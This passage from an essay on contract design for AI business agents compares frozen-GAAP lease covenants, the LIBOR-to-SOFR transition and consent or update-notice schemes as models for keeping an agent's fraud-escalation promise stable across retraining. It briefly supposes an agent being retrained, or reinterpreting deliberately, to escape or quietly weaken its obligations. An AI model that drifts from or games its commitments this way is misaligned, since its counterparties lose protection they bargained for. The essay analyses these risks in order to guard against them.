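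Two recent proposals for business agents separate changes to the agent from changes to its contract. In *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026), a company fixes its acceptance conditions before anyone starts tuning a new version, and a real change in requirements creates a new version of the contract. The company keeps separate histories for changes to the contract, corrections to the program that checks it, and improvements to the agent, which makes it harder to pass off a lower standard as a better agent. Under *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), only a contract's owner may change it, and its version number rises only when the required behaviour changes. Retraining A would therefore not change the promise. If the contract were between two companies, they would have to act together as its owner.

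A frozen reading also preserves the old A's mistakes, so the parties need a way to record corrections that both accept. New kinds of payment are harder to handle because anchor cases don't cover them and a pinned model may do little better than guess about an app that launched after its training. A could escalate such payments until the parties agree how to treat them, though B would have to spend some time reviewing them.

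The pinned model may also disappear, since a business that rents its model usually can't stop the provider from withdrawing it. *ECM Contracts* (2026), a proposal for the software modules that give robots their skills, keeps an old version available for at least one release cycle after marking it for removal, and lets old and new versions run side by side during the switch. A and B could use such an overlap to record the old model's verdicts on recent payments, so that their anchor cases are up to date when the model is withdrawn.

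### Loan agreements and the 2019 lease rules

Lenders have used a clause of this type for years. A bank often lends on the condition, called a covenant, that the borrower's debt stays below some multiple of its earnings. If the borrower breaks the covenant, the bank can sometimes demand its money back. According to Troutman (2019), most American credit agreements count "capital leases" as debt, and commonly define them as the leases that accounting rules require a company to put on its balance sheet. A change in accounting rules can therefore change what counts as debt under these agreements.

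Until 2019, a company that rented shops under ordinary "operating" leases reported the rent as an expense and mentioned future payments only in the notes to its accounts. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Gordon, Wang and Zhao, cites an official estimate from 2005 that American companies had about $1.25 trillion of such commitments outside their balance sheets. A new standard, ASC 842, required companies to report nearly all leases of more than twelve months as liabilities. It applied to public companies for financial years starting after 15 December 2018.

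Suppose a retailer owes $300 million and earns $100 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It has promised to keep its debt at or below 3.5 times those earnings. It pays $15 million a year in rent on its shops, and under the new rules, those leases count as a liability of $80 million.

| Rules used | Debt ($ million) | Earnings ($ million) | Ratio | Covenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
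| Old American rules | 300 | 100 | 3.0 | Kept |
| New American rules, if the lease liability counts as debt | 380 | 100 | 3.8 | Broken |
| New international rules | 380 | 115 | 3.3 | Kept |

Earnings rise in the last row because the international standard treats rent as interest and amortisation, which this measure leaves out. The retailer's business is the same in all three rows. Cleary Gottlieb's *Latest in European Leveraged Finance* warned borrowers of such sudden changes.

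An accounting-change clause, which lenders call "frozen GAAP" after the American accounting rules, prevents the problem. Law Insider's *Common use of Changes in GAAP Clause in Contracts* lists 74 contracts with one version, including a Cisco credit agreement. That version keeps leases on the old basis until the parties sign an amendment, and calls for a reconciliation of the ratio before and after the change. Wipfli's *Will the new lease accounting standard impact your debt covenants?* also describes a "semi-frozen" type, which requires the parties to renegotiate. In a version on Law Insider's *Common use of Accounting Principles Clause in Contracts*, either the borrower or the lenders can start the talks.

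Mondaq's *Operating Leases and Credit Agreements in the US* explains that lenders holding more than half of the loan usually have to approve an amendment, and that some clauses freezing the accounting rules work only if the borrower gives notice in time. A borrower that forgets could have its leases counted as debt.

The clauses seem to have worked. Gordon and colleagues found that over 90% of the loan contracts they studied left operating leases out of debt. According to Moss Adams' *How Will the New Lease Accounting Standard Impact Loan Covenants?*, the body that wrote the standard had expected little effect on existing covenants, partly because so many agreements had frozen or semi-frozen clauses. Companies began to borrow and buy property instead of leasing it, and lenders responded in later loans by writing more debt covenants with tighter limits.

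A similar clause would probably have prevented the lawsuit between Lloyds and the charity, because the bank would have kept calculating profit as it did in 1997. Such a clause would be harder to apply to A, because the old accounting rules are still in print and any accountant can apply them, but A's old reading exists only in its old weights and in any verdicts someone recorded.

### A replacement rate with a fixed correction

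A clause that freezes the old standard fails if that standard stops existing. The largest example is LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow without collateral. More than $200 trillion in contracts relied on it, according to the Federal Reserve's rule in the Federal Register (2023). Banks borrowed much less this way after the 2008 financial crisis, so LIBOR was based on few real transactions, and investigators found that some banks had manipulated it. The last panels of banks setting the dollar rate stopped on 30 June 2023.

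Most LIBOR contracts had terms for a few days without a published rate, but not for a permanent end to LIBOR. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee, a group of firms that the Federal Reserve convened to manage the move away from LIBOR, describes the old clauses in its closing report, ARRC (2023). Many required someone to ask banks for quotes, which the banks were unlikely to give. Without quotes, a floating-rate note typically became a fixed-rate note at the last published LIBOR, and a business loan moved to a rate well above LIBOR. Changing the terms often required the consent of every lender or noteholder.

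The committee chose a replacement called SOFR, the cost of borrowing overnight against US Treasury securities. It is normally lower than LIBOR because it includes almost no risk that a bank will fail. Simply swapping one for the other would have moved money from lenders to borrowers, so the committee added a correction. As Justia (2023) explains, this was the median difference between the two rates over five years. For three-month loans, the committee's official table, ARRC (2023), gives

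replacement rate = three-month Term SOFR + 0.26161%

On a loan of $10 million, the correction is worth $26,161 a year. Because it is fixed, the parties have nothing to dispute, but on most days it doesn't match the gap between LIBOR and SOFR. In a banking crisis, LIBOR would have risen far above SOFR. If the gap reached one percentage point, the lender would receive about $74,000 a year less than under LIBOR. According to the National Law Review, the Federal Reserve accepted some mismatch for derivatives to get one simple rule. For consumer loans, the correction was phased in over the first year.

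The committee at first also offered a clause that set out a quick procedure for agreeing on a new rate. In 2020 it stopped supporting that procedure for business loans because the procedure was harder to carry out, and it recommended only clauses that named the replacement. Contracts with no workable clause needed an act of Congress, which passed in 2022. The committee estimates that the whole transition took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work.

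For a time the British regulator also kept a "synthetic" dollar LIBOR in publication, made of Term SOFR plus the same fixed corrections. Contracts that mentioned only "LIBOR" could keep using a number with that name, although the regulator stated that it no longer represented the market LIBOR had measured. An AI provider does something similar when it puts a new model behind an old name, but in that case nobody corrects for the difference.

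A and B could agree in advance on a successor to the pinned model and on a correction, such as a lower threshold that restores the 50 escalations. This suits A's promise less well than it suited LIBOR, because a dollar of interest is worth the same whichever rate produced it, but escalating one payment doesn't make up for missing another.

### Notice of an update, and renewed consent

The parties can apply these clauses only if they know something has changed. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording agents' consent to one another's policies, includes a hash of the agent's model name, tools and settings in every consent record. A hash is a short code that changes whenever the data behind it change. If the hash changes, the agent has to re-evaluate every policy claim it accepted. The other party stores the records, which helps if the agent's operator doesn't want to keep them.

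The hash covers the model's name but not its weights, so it would miss an unannounced change that the provider made under the same name. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes to catch such changes by continually asking the model representative questions and checking whether its answers shift. If they did, the agent would stop work while someone retested it. A hash also doesn't show the size of a change, since editing one word in a prompt alters it as much as replacing the model. *ECM Contracts* addresses this by sorting releases according to how far each one's contract differs from the last. Some releases go straight into use, and others need new tests, human review or a planned migration.

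Notice of an update doesn't determine what A owes afterwards. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, invalidates permits issued under an older policy and requires explicit migration or fresh authorisation for long tasks. This default is safe for permissions, because the agent loses a power until someone renews it, but it would be bad for promises, because it would release A from its duty and remove B's protection.

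Ruan also proposes a procedure for moving contracts to an updated agent. A minor update, which keeps the agent within its certified baseline, needs only a shortened test. A major update gives the agent a new identity, and its running contracts must either end or pass to the new version through novation, in which all parties consent to replace the old contract with a new one. They would sign cryptographically, and work in progress would continue. Ruan presents this as a research plan, and nobody has reported trying it.

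The plan has two weak points. An update like A's would count as minor if the baseline required only 95% agreement across all payments. Also, if the contract ends when B refuses consent, a developer could retrain A to escape an unwanted promise. The clause should instead keep the old duty in force until B signs, although that gives B a veto.

### Checking at the moment of performance

An agent may act on information that went out of date while it was deciding. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. It reads the stock level, the supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval, then reasons for a second or more before it submits the order. Any of the four may change in that time.

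Their system rechecks all the inputs at a gate just before the order takes effect. A strict gate rejects the order if any input has changed. A recertifying gate checks whether the order is still acceptable under the current inputs. He and Yu ran 28 test sequences, most with a deliberate fault, 100 times each, and report that both gates handled every one as specified. An ordinary database let the order through every time the spending policy changed or the approval lapsed. When 20% of transactions had a changed input, the strict gate completed 80.1% of them and the recertifying gate 92.8%. The checks added about 3 milliseconds.

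The workload was simulated, and the paper's main example of a harmless change contains an error. The paper treats an order of 60 as still valid after existing commitments rise to 45 and the limit falls to 80, but the order would bring the total to 105. If the gate approved that order, as He and Yu report, it let the total exceed the limit. The result for the strict gate doesn't depend on whether the change was harmless.

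A gate could catch an account that was added to a police list seconds after A decided not to escalate a payment. It would not catch the effect of retraining, because He and Yu exclude the model's internal knowledge from their guarantee.

### A neutral decider, a stated purpose and an expiry date

The parties can leave disputed cases to someone else. Some LIBOR contracts gave one person the right to choose a new rate, and that person sometimes had money at stake, as a mortgage holder would. Under the LIBOR legislation, the official replacement applied automatically if that person missed the deadline, and anyone who chose the official rate was protected from lawsuits over that choice. A and B should likewise set a deadline and name a substitute that applies if their decider misses it. The decider also needs to see payments that A didn't escalate, and if it is a model, the parties have to pin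 its version too. A human decider costs more than a model but would have to judge only the disputed payments.

If an agreement states its purpose, whoever has to decide a case nobody foresaw can apply that purpose. Reinhart's *Got Leases?* suggests that lenders and borrowers can agree to negotiate later in good faith to preserve a covenant's original intent. That wording leaves a lot of room for dispute. A and B would do better to state a purpose they can check, for example that B's staff should see every payment with at least a 5% chance of fraud. B could then sample payments that A had passed and see how many turned out to be fraudulent.

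An expiry date is the easiest clause to write. LIBOR contracts that ran out before July 2023 needed no replacement rate. But a term's meaning can change a lot before even a short agreement ends. If A's developer made the ten small updates described earlier monthly, only 20 of the original 50 flags would be left after six months. Each renewal also gives either side a chance to leave or to ask for more.

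### What A owes under three of the clauses

Suppose the fallback clause names A's new version as the successor and lowers its threshold until it flags 50 payments. The new version still flags the same 40 payments and adds 10 more, of which perhaps 6 are among the original 50.

| Clause | Payments A must escalate | Original payments included | New payments included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | 50 | 50 | 0 |
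| Fallback with a correction | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Renewed consent, after B signs | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The fallback gives B the same amount of work as the frozen reading, but B loses 14 of the payments it bargained for. Under renewed consent, A owes the original 50 until B signs, and B can inspect the 20 it would lose before signing.

These three clauses work better together. The frozen reading can govern from day to day, renewed consent can let the parties move to the new version when it is better, and the fallback can apply if the pinned model disappears. B would still need the other clauses to handle changes in the facts and disputes about cases unlike any in the record.

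The table compares all the clauses, assuming that B holds its own copy of any records. The last column covers the case where a developer retrains A to owe less.

| Clause | The facts change | The trade's usage changes | Retraining changes A's reading | A reinterprets deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | Pinned model judges new cases, perhaps badly | Old usage stays | Covered | Covered, if B notices |
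| Accounting-change clause | Not covered | Old rules apply until both agree | Covered only if the clause names retraining | Covered for the changes it names |
| Fallback with a correction | Correction may go out of date | Not covered | Restores the number of cases, not the same cases | Partly, if the parties fix the correction in advance |
| Notice and re-examination | Not covered | Not covered | Reveals the change | Makes it harder to hide |
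| Renewed consent | Not covered | Parties may adopt the new usage | Covered | Covered, but B gains a veto |
| Check at performance | Covered | Only if someone updates the written policy | Not covered | Not covered |
| Neutral decider | Covered | Decider chooses | Covered | Covered, if the decider sees every payment |
| Stated purpose | Guides the answer | Guides the answer | Guides the answer | Helps B to prove it |
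| Expiry date | Limits how long it matters | Limits how long it matters | Limits how long it matters | Limits A's gain |
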